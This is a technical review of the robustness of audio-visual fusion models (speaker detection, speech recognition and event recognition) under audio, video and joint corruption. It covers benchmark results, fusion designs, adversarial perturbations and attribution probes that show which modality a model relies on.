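# Robustness of audio-visual fusion models to corrupted sound, corrupted video and both at once

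## How audio and video are combined and how each can fail

Audio-visual fusion models are machine-learning systems that combine sound and video to work out who is speaking, what someone says or what is happening in a scene. They are used in video conferencing, speech transcription, automatic video editing and robots that interact with people. Each kind of input is called a modality. Using two helps because they often fail separately. For example, a speaker's lips may still be visible when a passing lorry drowns out their voice, and their voice can still be heard when a hand covers their mouth. Fusion models only partly compensate for a degraded input, however. They lose accuracy when one input degrades and lose more when both do. One explanation, published in July 2026, is that training never explicitly ties the two inputs together.

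### One clip through a detector

Active speaker detection (ASD) means deciding, frame by frame, whether a visible person is speaking. *A Light Weight Model for Active Speaker Detection* (Liao, Duan and colleagues, 2023) introduces Light-ASD, a detector with about a million parameters, designed with phones and live television in mind. Given two seconds of video in which a woman talks at a crowded dinner table, Light-ASD would judge whether she is speaking in each frame.

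A face detector crops the woman's face out of every frame. At 25 frames per second, that gives 50 greyscale crops, each 112 pixels square. For each short slice of the soundtrack, 13 numbers called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) summarise how the sound's energy spreads over low and high frequencies. A new slice starts every 10 milliseconds, so the clip has about 200 slices, four to each video frame. *Revisiting Active Speaker Detection* (Nguyen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives this ratio as standard for the task.

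Two small convolutional networks then encode the video and audio separately. The visual encoder turns the crops into an embedding of 128 numbers per frame that reflects the shape and movement of the face. The audio encoder also produces 128 numbers per frame, pooling every four audio slices into one to match the video frames. The detector adds the two embeddings element by element and passes the result to a classifier built around a gated recurrent unit, a network that processes a sequence while keeping a memory of earlier steps. This unit processes the sequence both forwards and backwards, so the result for each frame also depends on its neighbours. Liao and colleagues found that removing the unit lowered the detector's score from 94.1 to 88.0 out of 100.

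The classifier's last layer gives two numbers per frame, r₁ for speaking and r₀ for not speaking, and converts them into a probability:

p = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₀))

If the numbers are 2 and 0, p comes to 0.88, and the system marks the woman as speaking.

Training adjusts every weight in this chain to bring p closer to human annotators' labels. Liao and colleagues minimise the error of the combined prediction plus half the error of a prediction from the face alone. They left out a prediction from the sound alone because the soundtrack can show that somebody at the table is talking, but not whether it is this woman. None of these error terms compares the audio embedding with the visual one. The addition also makes no adjustment for noise. If noise shifts the audio embedding, the sum shifts by exactly the same amount, however clear the picture is, and only the classifier downstream can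 compensate.

### Early, intermediate and late fusion

Adding embeddings is a form of intermediate fusion, in which each modality passes through its own encoder and the model combines the resulting features. *MILES* (2025), a paper on balancing modalities during training, describes intermediate fusion as the most common setting, and summation and concatenation as its most widely used forms. Concatenation joins the two lists of 128 numbers into one list of 256, and the next layer applies weights to all of them.

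Early fusion would join the woman's face and voice before any encoding. Each frame of the clip would enter a single network as 12,544 pixel values and 52 MFCC values. Such a network could in principle detect fine correspondences, like lips closing just before the burst of a "p". But the inputs differ greatly in size and structure, which *An Overview of Deep-Learning-Based Audio-Visual Speech Enhancement and Separation* (2020) gives as the disadvantage of early fusion.

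Late fusion runs a complete detector on each modality and combines only their outputs. For example, a detector that works from the face might give 0.9, while one that works from the sound gives 0.3 because a lorry has just drowned out the speech. The system averages them to 0.6. According to the same overview, engineers like late fusion because they can reuse single-modality models refined over many years, and because two estimates of the same quantity are easy to combine. The second reason is doubtful for ASD, since the audio score covers everyone at the table and the video score covers only one woman.

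Papers define the types of fusion differently. *Reliable Multimodal Learning Via Multi-Level Adaptive DeConfusion* (2025) places early fusion at the level of raw data, whereas the 2020 overview places it at the level of features. In *Attention Bottlenecks for Multimodal Fusion* (2021), "early", "mid" and "late" describe the layers of one network at which the streams may exchange information. *Audio-Visual Event Localization in Unconstrained Videos* (2018) reports that "late fusion" beat "decision fusion", so late fusion does not always mean combining decisions. Evaluating a claim that one type is more robust therefore requires checking where the model combines the streams.

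### Tasks and scores

The dominant benchmark for ASD is *AVA-ActiveSpeaker* (Roth, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019), which contains about 38 hours of film faces that annotators labeled as speaking or not. Its usual score is mean average precision (mAP). The calculation ranks every face in every frame by the detector's probability that it is speaking, highest first. The precision at each face that really is speaking is the share of faces down to that point that are speaking, and the average precision is the average of these values. If four faces are ranked in the order speaking, silent, speaking, silent, the precisions are 1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. The "mean" is taken over classes, but ASD scores only one, so mAP here equals the average precision.

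mAP depends only on the order in which a detector ranks faces by their probability of speaking. If noise halved every probability, mAP would not change, but a product that marks anyone above 0.5 as speaking would find no speakers. A detector that ranked faces at random would score about 25 on AVA-ActiveSpeaker, not 50, because about a quarter of the labelled face time is audible speech.

Adding sound to video improves results considerably on this measure. Roth and colleagues' best video-only model scored 71.1 on held-out clips, and the version with sound scored 82.1. They explain that eating, yawning or a hand raised to the mouth can confuse a model that has only the picture. *Dual-Stream Decoupled Learning for Temporal Consistency and Speaker Interaction in AVSD* (2025) has since reported 95.6, but the strongest detector that Nguyen and colleagues tried on their own collection of real-world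 video scored only 83.2.

Audio-visual speech recognition (AVSR) turns sound and lip movements into text, and its main score is word error rate (WER):

WER = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the correct text

If someone says "put the red cup down" and the system writes "put a red cup down now", one word is wrong and one is extra. That makes two errors for five spoken words, so the WER is 40%. Lower is better, and the WER can exceed 100% if the system adds enough extra words. The total doesn't show how many errors of each kind there were. In tests of dictation software on quiet English, *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) found that extra words contributed 3.7 percentage points to the WER of Google's Gemini, while wrong words contributed 2.1. Character error rate is calculated the same way, but with characters instead of words. *The Multimodal Information Based Speech Processing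 (MISP) 2025 Challenge* (2025), a competition that included AVSR, also counted spaces as characters.

Event recognition assigns a clip a label such as "baby laughter". *AVROBUSTBENCH* (Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2025) measures it by accuracy, the share of clips given the right label, except on a dataset where a clip can have several of 527 labels. For that dataset it uses mAP, the mean of the average precision scores for each class.

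### Corruption and how to measure it

Audio corruption is any degradation of the sound, for example by traffic, music or a second conversation. Visual corruption includes motion blur, low resolution, a rapid turn of the head and a cup in front of the mouth. Joint corruption affects both streams at once, often from a single cause. Maharana and colleagues built their benchmark around such shared causes. Their simulated wind adds noise to the soundtrack and blurs the picture, their simulated crowd adds shouting and blocks the view, and their "interference" rotates frames and cuts the sound, as a person fumbling with a camera and microphone might. Most earlier tests corrupted a single stream, or both with unrelated disturbances.

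A missing modality is the extreme case of corruption. The survey *Deep Multimodal Learning with Missing Modality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists broken sensors, failed data transmission and privacy concerns among the causes. It also cites early work on emotion recognition in which microphone noise or a blocked camera made some samples useless, so enough corruption amounts to absence. But a system can detect a dead camera and switch to sound alone, whereas a covered face still yields 128 numbers, which Light-ASD adds to the sum as usual.

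For sound, severity has a unit. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise, in decibels:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(speech power / noise power)

Suppose the woman's voice has a power of 0.04 in arbitrary units and a recording of café noise has a power of 0.01. Mixing them unchanged gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 × log₁₀(4), or about 6 dB. At 0 dB the two powers are equal. For a test at -10 dB, the noise needs ten times the power of the voice, or 0.4, so the tester must multiply the power of the café recording by 40. Because power is proportional to the square of amplitude, this means multiplying the waveform by about 6.3.

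Video has no such common unit. Testers use severity levels from 1 to 5, or paste objects over the face, and nobody can say how many decibels a covered mouth is worth. Even for sound, equal SNR does not mean equal damage. Ok, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Bottleneck Fusion For Noise Robust Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, trained speech recognisers with babble, the noise of many voices, and tested them on pink and white noise too, two kinds of steady hiss. They also varied the layer of the 12-layer encoders at which audio and video begin to exchange information. At -7.5 dB the word error rates were:

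| Exchange begins | Babble (used in training) | Pink noise | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 11.2% | 34.1% | 56.0% |
| At layer 4 | 11.8% | 25.4% | 40.7% |
| At layer 8 | 15.2% | 30.4% | 46.4% |

Exchanging information between audio and video from the start worked best on the noise used in training and worst on both unfamiliar noises. This is consistent with very early mixing fitting the training noise too closely, but the evidence comes from one architecture. *Attentive Fusion Enhanced Audio-Visual Encoding for Transformer Based Robust Speech Recognition* (2020) found early fusion best and late fusion worst in every noisy condition it tested, so the best depth for fusion remains unsettled.

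### Bias and shortcuts

A model has a modality bias if it relies more heavily on one modality, and this bias may be justified. Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026), in *Dr. SHAP-AV*, point out that sound encodes the full speech signal at fine time resolution, while many speech sounds look nearly identical on the lips. For example, "pat", "bat" and "mat" are hard to tell apart by eye. It is therefore reasonable for a speech recogniser to rely mostly on sound in a quiet room.

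Training labels also affect how much a model relies on each stream. *Listening without Looking* (2025) found that a leading video captioning model relied predominantly on sound. Training on captions that described both streams made it rely on them more evenly. The original bias may have been reasonable given the captions used in the original training.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In one of their examples, a network seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays, but it had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

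Suppose a studio turned on each actor's microphone only during that actor's lines, leaving a faint hiss under every spoken passage. An active speaker detection (ASD) model trained on the studio's films could score well by relying on the hiss. Testing it on held-out films from the same studio would not reveal this, because they have the hiss too, but testing it on a video call without the hiss would.

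Reliance on one modality and the use of shortcuts can occur separately. A recogniser can depend on sound for good reason without using a shortcut. A detector can weigh face and voice equally and still use a bad cue in each, such as an open mouth in the video and hiss in the audio. Cappellazzo and colleagues found that recognisers still rely heavily on audio at -10 dB. The voice is still a genuine cue at that noise level, though a weak one, so a model that gives it too much weight has failed to adjust but has not necessarily learned a shortcut.

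### The claim and its four parts

Hong, Park and Kwon (2026), in *C³ASD*, attribute the weakness of current detectors under corruption to a lack of explicit consistency constraints, which are training terms that penalise disagreement between the modalities' embeddings or predictions. They argue that without these terms, models learn "fragile modality-specific shortcuts". They add consistency terms to Light-ASD and report better scores under corruption. Their explanation holds only if four conditions are met.

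1. Models lean on one modality. Measurements of what a trained model uses can test this directly.
2. The cue they lean on is fragile. A drop in score under noise is not enough to show it, because even an ideal detector does worse when noise destroys information. The drop has to be larger than the lost information explains, or someone has to identify the cue and show that it stops working.
3. The missing constraint is the cause. There are rival explanations: the models may have met too little heavy noise in training, or plain addition may give a ruined embedding too much influence. The streams are also not wholly untied as things stand, since both encoders train towards the same label.
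4. Adding the constraint cures the fault. Scores under corruption should rise, and they should rise because the model depends less on the fragile cue.

Hong and colleagues' improved scores bear most directly on the last of these, but they don't establish the cause. Even if adding a consistency term helps, its absence may not have caused the problem, because the term might make embeddings steadier whatever made them unsteady. Telling these possibilities apart requires a comparison with models that get some other help, such as noisy training data, and no consistency term.

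## Corruption tests and the accuracy models lose

Most of the available figures on joint corruption come from AVROBUSTBENCH, in which Maharana and colleagues pair each corruption of the sound with a matching corruption of the video. They applied the pairs to test clips from four public collections. Three of these hold YouTube clips of about ten seconds: AudioSet (16,742 clips, 527 labels), VGGSound (14,046 clips, 309 labels) and Kinetics-Sounds (3,111 clips, 32 labels). The fourth, EPIC-Kitchens, holds 205 videos of kitchen work filmed from the cook's viewpoint, averaging 7.4 minutes. The models' weights did not change between the clean and corrupted tests.

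### How the benchmark corrupts and scores a clip

There are 15 pairs of corruptions. Five are digital (Gaussian, impulse, shot and speckle noise, and heavy compression). Six imitate weather or surroundings (snow, frost, spatter, wind, rain and underwater conditions). The other four imitate a concert, smoke with sirens, a crowd and interference with the equipment. Each pair has five levels of severity, which makes 75 test conditions.

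The signal-to-noise ratio sets how bad the sound gets for all corruptions except compression and interference. It falls from 40 dB at severity 1 to 0 dB at severity 5. Each visual corruption has its own settings. For example, interference at severity 5 rotates frames by up to 35 degrees and silences half of the sound.

Maharana and colleagues summarise the damage with two scores:

absolute robustness = 1 − (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / 100

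relative robustness = 1 − (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / clean accuracy

CAV-MAE is a model in which separate audio and visual encoders feed a joint encoder. Its accuracy is 65.50% on clean VGGSound clips and 35.54% at severity 5, averaged over the 15 corruptions. The loss is 29.96 points, so its absolute robustness is 1 − 0.2996, or 0.70. Its relative robustness is 1 − 29.96/65.50, or 0.54, which means it keeps 54% of its clean accuracy.

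Absolute robustness overrates weak models, because a model with a low score on clean data can lose only a few points. Wav2CLIP's mAP on AudioSet falls from 3.14 to 1.74 under corruption, a loss of nearly half, yet its absolute robustness is above 0.98, the highest in the benchmark. Relative robustness is therefore the better guide here, though it has its own weakness with models that start low.

Six models from 2022 to 2024 were tested on the YouTube collections. UAVM, CAV-MAE and EquiAV are supervised, meaning they learned each collection's classes from labelled clips. AudioCLIP, ImageBind and Wav2CLIP were used zero-shot, without that training. They place sounds, pictures and text in one embedding space and label a clip with the class name whose embedding is closest. The table gives scores on clean clips and on clips corrupted at severity 5, with relative robustness (corrupted score divided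 by clean score) in brackets.

| Model | VGGSound, accuracy | Kinetics-Sounds, accuracy | AudioSet, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAVM | 65.8 → 27.4 (0.42) | 78.1 → 48.1 (0.62) | 47.6 → 31.9 (0.67) |
| CAV-MAE | 65.5 → 35.5 (0.54) | 88.1 → 58.2 (0.66) | 49.9 → 32.0 (0.64) |
| EquiAV | 61.9 → 33.8 (0.55) | 86.0 → 63.7 (0.74) | not tested |
| AudioCLIP | 26.8 → 11.1 (0.42) | 51.0 → 23.6 (0.46) | 29.0 → 12.1 (0.42) |
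| ImageBind | 28.2 → 10.3 (0.36) | 52.5 → 26.8 (0.51) | 18.4 → 10.0 (0.54) |
| Wav2CLIP | 24.3 → 5.0 (0.21) | 52.7 → 17.3 (0.33) | 3.1 → 1.7 (0.55) |

The supervised models lose between 22 and 38 points on VGGSound and Kinetics-Sounds but only 16 to 18 on AudioSet. Maharana and colleagues attribute this partly to AudioSet's two million uncurated training clips, which contain a lot of natural noise, and partly to its metric, mAP, which is less sensitive than accuracy to small changes in a model's scores. Too little exposure to noise in training is one of the competing explanations for fragility, but it can't fully explain this difference, because CAV-MAE keeps slightly more of its clean score on the tidier Kinetics-Sounds clips than on AudioSet.

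CAV-MAE's accuracy on VGGSound depends heavily on the kind of corruption. It averages 21% under digital corruptions, 40% under environmental ones and 46% under those that imitate people and events. Accuracy is lowest under compression, at 17.3%, and highest under interference, at 54.9%. Losses generally grow steadily with severity, but they level off under interference.

EPIC-Kitchens tests whether a model can name the object and the action in a kitchen scene. Under corruption, the accuracy of TBN, which combines features within short time windows, drops from 47.3% to 25.7% on objects and from 66.0% to 52.4% on actions. TIM, which uses longer stretches of sound and video, loses less accuracy, dropping from 67.3% to 49.4% on objects and from 77.1% to 66.6% on actions. Maharana and colleagues suggest that the longer context makes TIM less dependent on damaged segments. This explanation doesn't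 fit well with their tests, which corrupt every frame and so leave no clean video to use. TIM also has 14 times as many parameters as TBN and uses different feature extractors, and either difference could account for the gap.

### One corrupted stream against two

The benchmark also includes tests in which only the sound or only the picture is corrupted. The results for CAV-MAE at severity 5 are:

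| Condition | VGGSound | Kinetics-Sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65.50% | 88.10% |
| Video corrupted | 56.04% (−9.46) | 75.46% (−12.64) |
| Sound corrupted | 50.48% (−15.02) | 81.03% (−7.07) |
| Both corrupted | 35.54% (−29.96) | 58.15% (−29.95) |

On VGGSound, the accuracy losses from corrupting only the sound and only the video add up to 24.48 points, and the loss from corrupting both at once is 5.48 points larger than that sum. On Kinetics-Sounds, the separate losses add up to 19.71 points, and the loss from corrupting both is 10.24 points larger.

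A simple count shows where such an excess can come from. Suppose that corruption wipes out a stream completely, and consider the clips that the model gets right when both streams are clean. For some of them, either stream is enough. Corrupting one stream costs none of these clips, while corrupting both costs all of them. Other clips need both streams, and these count twice in the sum of the single losses but only once in the joint loss. Clips that depend on one particular stream cancel out. That leaves:

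joint loss − sum of single losses = clips where either stream is enough − clips that need both

A positive difference therefore means that one stream can substitute for the other more often than the two depend on each other. On this reading, sound and picture overlap more in Kinetics-Sounds than in VGGSound.

The count is only a rough model, because severity 5 damages a stream without wiping it out. If recognising a clip takes five units of evidence and each intact stream supplies four, halving one stream leaves six units, which is enough, while halving both leaves only four. The joint loss then exceeds the sum of the single losses, even though neither intact stream is enough by itself. So the excess shows that a clean stream can make up for a damaged one, but not that either stream is sufficient alone.

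The excess loss remains when the separate losses are multiplied instead of added. If each corruption independently removed its own fraction of the correct answers, CAV-MAE would score 43.2% on VGGSound and 69.4% on Kinetics-Sounds with both streams corrupted, but it scores 35.5% and 58.2%.

*Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) studied the same question by blanking out stretches of Kinetics-Sounds clips. The model it tested added audio and visual features together, much as Light-ASD does. Blanking sound and picture at the same moments hurt its performance more than blanking the same amount of each at different moments. Both conditions removed equal amounts of data, so the difference must come from losing both streams at once, when neither could make up for the other.

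These results are not evidence of a fault, because a model that used its backup stream perfectly would lose very little in the single tests and would show a larger excess. The single losses show that how much a model relies on each modality depends on the dataset. With the same architecture, corrupted sound lowers accuracy more than corrupted video on VGGSound, and the reverse is true on Kinetics-Sounds. This matches where Maharana and colleagues find most of the useful information in each dataset.

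### Exchange between the streams, and alignment

UAVM passes the sound and then the picture through the same layers and averages the two predictions. Maharana and colleagues attribute its accuracy losses on VGGSound and Kinetics-Sounds to the lack of any exchange between the modalities, in the network or in its training loss. This is close to the claim that detectors are fragile because nothing links their two inputs. The AudioSet results are evidence against this explanation, however, because there UAVM keeps 67% of its clean score and CAV-MAE keeps 64%.

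Models trained to align their modalities hold up no better than UAVM, which suggests that a missing tie between modalities is not the main problem. AudioCLIP, ImageBind and Wav2CLIP all learned by contrastive alignment, which pulls matching pairs of embeddings together and pushes other pairs apart. On Kinetics-Sounds, all three keep a smaller share of their accuracy than UAVM does. On VGGSound, ImageBind and Wav2CLIP keep much less than UAVM, and AudioCLIP keeps almost the same share (41.6% against 41.7%). Maharana and colleagues think the contrastive loss is at fault, because it rewards telling one clip from another and does nothing to make the link between sound and picture survive noise.

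But this comparison is weak evidence either way, because the two groups differ in too many other ways. The zero-shot models never learned the benchmark's classes from labels. They have to match a damaged clip to the embedding of a class name, which stays the same however the clip is damaged. Changing ImageBind's text from a plain description to "a noisy photo" of the class made almost no difference. The zero-shot models' clean accuracy on VGGSound is below 30%, so many of their correct answers probably had small margins that a slight disturbance could overturn. They also learned from different data, but Wav2CLIP still lost 19.3 of its 24.3 points even though its pre-training included VGGSound.

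CAV-MAE and EquiAV also went through contrastive audio-visual pre-training before their training on labels, which complicates both readings, because the table doesn't compare aligned models with unaligned ones. UAVM and the three zero-shot models all average the outputs of separate audio and visual passes. Averaging gives a corrupted stream the same weight as a clean one, which could explain the VGGSound ranking even if alignment plays no part.

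A retrieval test measures the alignment directly. Given the picture from one clip, CAV-MAE must find the matching sound among 1,545 VGGSound candidates. It ranks the right sound first in 12.6% of cases on clean data and 1.5% on corrupted data. From sound to picture, the rate falls from 12.8% to 2.2%. Picking one clip out of 1,545 is harder than picking one label out of 309, so the task explains some of the steeper fall. Even so, a model trained to match clean sounds with clean pictures can lose most of that ability when the data is corrupted.

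### Losses beyond the missing information

In the benchmark's sound separation test, a large drop under noise is not enough to reveal a fragile cue. DAVIS, which uses video to help isolate an instrument's sound, has a signal-to-distortion ratio of 11.68 dB on 250 clean music clips and averages 0.18 dB under corruption. A system that removed every other instrument perfectly but left in noise as strong as the target would also score about 0 dB. SAMA-AVS, which marks the pixels of whatever is making a sound, also lost accuracy under corruption; its overlap score on clean data was 81.6%.

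A model's error on a corrupted clip is evidence of the model's failure only if a person or another system can still recognise the clip. Maharana and colleagues gave 30 volunteers 30 difficult VGGSound clips at severity 5, and the volunteers chose the right label about 89% of the time, so the information was largely still there, at least for people. CAV-MAE scored 35.5%, but the gap is not a fair measure of the model's failure because the volunteers chose among 20 labels instead of 309. Nobody ran the models on the same 30 clips with the same 20 choices.

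VideoLLaMA-2, a language model that takes sound and video as input, is less accurate than CAV-MAE on clean VGGSound clips (55.8% against 65.5%) but more accurate under compression (39.9% against 17.3%) and speckle noise (42.7% against 25.3%). The compressed clips must therefore contain enough information to identify at least 39.9% of them, so lost information can't fully explain CAV-MAE's drop to 17.3%. The comparison doesn't identify which cue failed, and the pattern doesn't hold for every corruption, since VideoLLaMA-2 does worse than CAV-MAE under shot noise.

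The clearest sign of avoidable loss is in *RobustA* (AlMarri, Liaqat and colleagues, 2025), where a detector of violence in video did worse with corrupted sound than with no sound. *RobustA* tested XDVioDet, which concatenates audio and visual features, on the 800 test videos of the XD-Violence dataset. Instead of raising the severity step by step, it raised the share of test videos that were corrupted, from none to all. XDVioDet's average precision was 78.4 on clean data and 69.1 with the sound removed. With the sound corrupted in every video, it ranged from 63.1 to 68.3, depending on which of eight corruptions was used.

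All eight kinds of damaged sound gave worse results than no sound. A detector that recognised the damage could have ignored the audio and scored 69.1, so up to six points of the loss were avoidable. Corrupted video, however, always gave better results than no video (49.5 average precision). This pattern fits the explanation that simple ways of combining features give a ruined embedding too much influence, which could happen whether or not the detector had learned a shortcut.

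AlMarri and colleagues also tested three joint corruptions, and in each of them the joint loss again exceeded the sum of the single losses:

| Joint corruption | Loss from video alone | Loss from sound alone | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur and babble | 8.9 | 10.2 | 23.7 |
| Brightness and random dropout | 4.6 | 14.8 | 24.2 |
| Bit errors and channel noise | 12.8 | 12.8 | 32.9 |

The last pair left XDVioDet at 45.5, which is lower than its score with intact sound and no picture.

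Their remedy is to train a single detector on audio features and visual features in turn, never on the two joined together, so that it has to work with either. In use, the system scores each modality separately and takes a weighted average, with less weight on features that look unlike the clean training data. With all the video corrupted, average precision rose from 65.6 to 72.4, averaged over the eight visual corruptions. The gain was smaller for corrupted sound, from 65.9 to 68.6, and ranged from 0.9 to 14.0 points for the pairs that corrupted both sound and video.

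AlMarri and colleagues compared weightings for three corruptions, and in all three, equal weights already beat the original detector. Some of the benefit therefore came from training each modality to stand alone. Sharing one detector probably pulls the two kinds of feature together, but no term in the training loss compares them. Even with the remedy, the detector scored lower with damaged sound than with no sound (68.6 against 72.6). The remedy also lowered the score of RTFM, a detector that corrupted audio had barely affected, from 77.4 to 74.2.

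### Worst-case perturbations

Unlike wind or babble, an adversarial perturbation is designed to fool the model. The attacker works out which tiny change to the input would increase the model's error most, and adds it. The usual fast method shifts every input value by a small fixed amount in whichever direction raises the error. People can't see the change, so almost no information is lost, and any drop in accuracy is due to a weakness in the model.

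In *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?* (2021), Tian and Xu attacked models that recognise musical instruments and human actions. On clean clips, the instrument model that used both sound and picture was 88.5% accurate, against 81.7% for a picture-only model. An attack on the sound alone cut the combined model's accuracy to 51.9%, far below the picture-only model's, even though its picture was untouched. When the attack covered both streams, the combined model was slightly more accurate than the picture-only model on instruments (15.4% against 11.5%) but less accurate on actions (8.1% against 18.7%). Adding a modality gives an attacker another input to corrupt and doesn't reliably make a model more robust.

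When both streams were attacked, the instrument model scored 15.4% if it concatenated features and 3.9% if it added them. Concatenation at least keeps a damaged embedding separate from a clean one until the next layer. The test set had only 104 clips, so these scores represent 16 and 4 correct clips.

Tian and Xu also trained two versions of the instrument model, one with a term that makes audio and visual embeddings more similar and one with a term that makes them less similar. With both streams under attack, the first term raised accuracy from 15.4% to 31.7%, as the consistency explanation predicts, but the second raised it to 36.5%. With only the sound under attack, the first term raised accuracy from 51.9% to 52.9%, and the second raised it to 70.2%. Because opposite terms both helped, the improvement from adding a consistency term is weak evidence that the model was vulnerable for lack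 of one.

The 2025 follow-up by Zhang and colleagues found that perturbations computed for one audio-visual model often fool others. Models that fuse by concatenation resisted many of these single-model attacks relatively well. However, perturbations computed on seven models at once fooled them about 80% of the time with the simplest method and every time with the strongest ones. Training on attacked examples worked about 11 points better than the other defences, including Tian and Xu's, which pushes the embeddings apart. Resistance to an attacker may not carry over to rain or traffic, though.

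### Real recordings

Synthetic corruptions are convenient because each corrupted clip can be compared with its clean version, but they are somewhat artificial. In AVROBUSTBENCH, falling snow makes a soft, airy sound that at severity 5 is as powerful as the sound of the dog or drill in the clip. Sound and picture also degrade together to the same nominal level, whereas a real gust can ruin the audio and leave the image untouched. When recorded noise is added to a finished clip, the people in it don't react by leaning in, talking over a neighbour or turning away from the camera.

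The ninth CHiME speech recognition challenge included a task on simultaneous conversations, described by Nguyen, Zmolikova and colleagues (2025) in *A Cocktail-Party Benchmark*. They recorded up to eight people holding up to four conversations at once around a table, using one 360-degree camera and its built-in microphone. Systems had to transcribe each person separately. Those that used only sound had word error rates above 100%. The best existing audio-visual recogniser that the organisers tried reached 55.4%, and further training on recordings from the task lowered that to 49.9%. Most of the remaining errors were extra words.

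The second-placed entry did much better, with an error rate of 33.7% on the development recordings, as Klement, Polok and colleagues (2026) report in *BUT System Description for CHiME-9 MCoRec Challenge*. For comparison, they cite rates of 1.5% and 0.9% for leading systems on two standard collections of broadcast speech and talks. At every moment, their recogniser computes a gate that sets how much it relies on the sound and how much on the speaker's lips. During training, they blanked out stretches of each.

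These results agree with the synthetic tests that video helps a great deal when the sound is bad, and that systems that do very well on clean benchmarks lose much of their accuracy outside them. But they can't confirm the size of the losses. The increase from about 1% to 33.7% reflects corruption, but also distance from the microphone, a change of system, and casual conversation around a table instead of a talk. Without a clean version of the same scene from the same camera and microphone, it is impossible to calculate relative robustness or to tell how much of the loss comes from the sound and how much from the picture.

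Klement and colleagues found that simulated recordings can replace real ones as training material. They built about 1,500 hours of artificial mixtures by overlapping the speech of two to four people, and added overlapped recordings of meetings. A recogniser trained on these alone had an error rate of 37.9% on the real conversations, about the same as one trained only on the task's own recordings (38.2%). Training on the artificial mixtures and then on the real recordings lowered the error rate to 33.7%. The simulated material imitated the specific difficulty of the task, several people talking at once, and generic noise might not have helped as much.

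## Probes that show which modality a trained model uses

A corruption test measures how much accuracy a model loses, but it doesn't show which input the model relied on. Researchers can find out in three ways: they can remove an input and measure how much worse the model does, estimate how much each input contributed to an output, or read and alter the signals inside the model. These methods can give different results for the same model because they measure different things.

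### Removal, attribution and internal probes

The simplest probe removes one input and measures how far the model's performance drops. Suppose a speech recogniser gives the right word a probability of 0.9 with both sound and lip video, 0.8 with sound alone, 0.3 with lip video alone and 0 with neither. Removing the sound lowers the probability by 0.6, and removing the video lowers it by 0.1. These drops add up to 0.7 rather than 0.9, because either input can supply the remaining 0.2. Removal therefore understates how much the model uses an input when the other input can replace it.

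Attribution methods divide up the whole 0.9. One of them, the Shapley value, comes from cooperative game theory, where it splits a payoff among players who earned it together. The calculation adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each input with the average amount by which it raises the output when it arrives. Two inputs can arrive in two orders, so the credits are:

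audio = ½ × (0.9 − 0.3) + ½ × (0.8 − 0) = 0.7

video = ½ × (0.9 − 0.8) + ½ × (0.3 − 0) = 0.2

The credits add up to 0.9, and audio has 78% of the total. With n inputs, the credit for input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. f(S) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in S, and |S| is the number of those inputs. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those inputs come before i.

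Internal probes require access to the model's weights. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some fact, such as which sound is playing, from the numbers inside one layer. If it succeeds, the layer contains the information, though later layers may not use it. In a transformer network, each position collects information from other positions through a mechanism called attention. An attention knockout blocks some of these connections and checks whether the output changes, which directly tests whether the model uses the information they carry. Token tracing works backwards from a generated word to calculate how much of its score came from each input position.

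### Speech recognisers

In March 2026, Cappellazzo and colleagues applied removal and Shapley values to six speech recognisers. Three (AV-HuBERT, Auto-AVSR and Whisper-Flamingo) have a decoder that generates the transcript from encoded sound and lip movements. The other three (Llama-AVSR, Llama-SMoP and Omni-AVSR) feed both into a large language model. The test speech came from LRS3, a collection of TED talks, and for four models also from LRS2, a collection of BBC programmes.

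On clean speech, removing the video left every model's word error rate close to its usual level. Removing the sound raised the error rate of most models by a factor of ten to a hundred. AV-HuBERT and Omni-AVSR performed better without sound than the other four models, and only their training included lip-reading (transcribing speech from video alone).

This is probably because a recogniser that always has sound in training can get most words right from sound, which leaves few errors for the visual encoder to learn from. When a model trains on lip-reading without sound, it can reduce its error only by using the lips. This also trains the decoder to work without sound, so part of the advantage may come from having trained under the test condition. The comparison can't separate these two effects because the six models differ in many other ways.

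To calculate Shapley values, Cappellazzo and colleagues treated each short slice of encoded sound or video as a separate input. They divided credit for the log-probability of each piece of text the recogniser had written among these inputs. There were too many combinations of slices to try them all, so they took 2,000 samples and replaced the missing slices with zeros. They then added up the absolute values of the credits and calculated audio's share of the total.

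On clean LRS3 speech, audio's share was between 63% and 73% for most of the models. With babble at -10 dB, it was between 38% and 46%. Auto-AVSR was the exception, at about 57% whatever the noise level. The audio shares on LRS2 were:

| Model | Clean | 0 dB | -5 dB | -10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-AVSR | 65.4% | 62.2% | 52.7% | 46.0% |
| Omni-AVSR | 59.9% | 57.3% | 48.8% | 42.7% |
| Auto-AVSR | 56.5% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 55.3% |
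| Whisper-Flamingo | 94.7% | 93.1% | 90.2% | 88.3% |

Cappellazzo and colleagues attribute Auto-AVSR's flat profile to its fusion layer, which applies the same learned weights to clean and corrupted inputs. The addition step in Light-ASD has the same limitation.

Whisper-Flamingo's audio share at -10 dB was 88% on LRS2 but only about 40% on LRS3. The likely cause is that its video encoder was trained on LRS3 but not LRS2, so its visual features were poorly suited to LRS2's BBC footage. Relying heavily on audio can therefore be reasonable when a model's visual features are weak.

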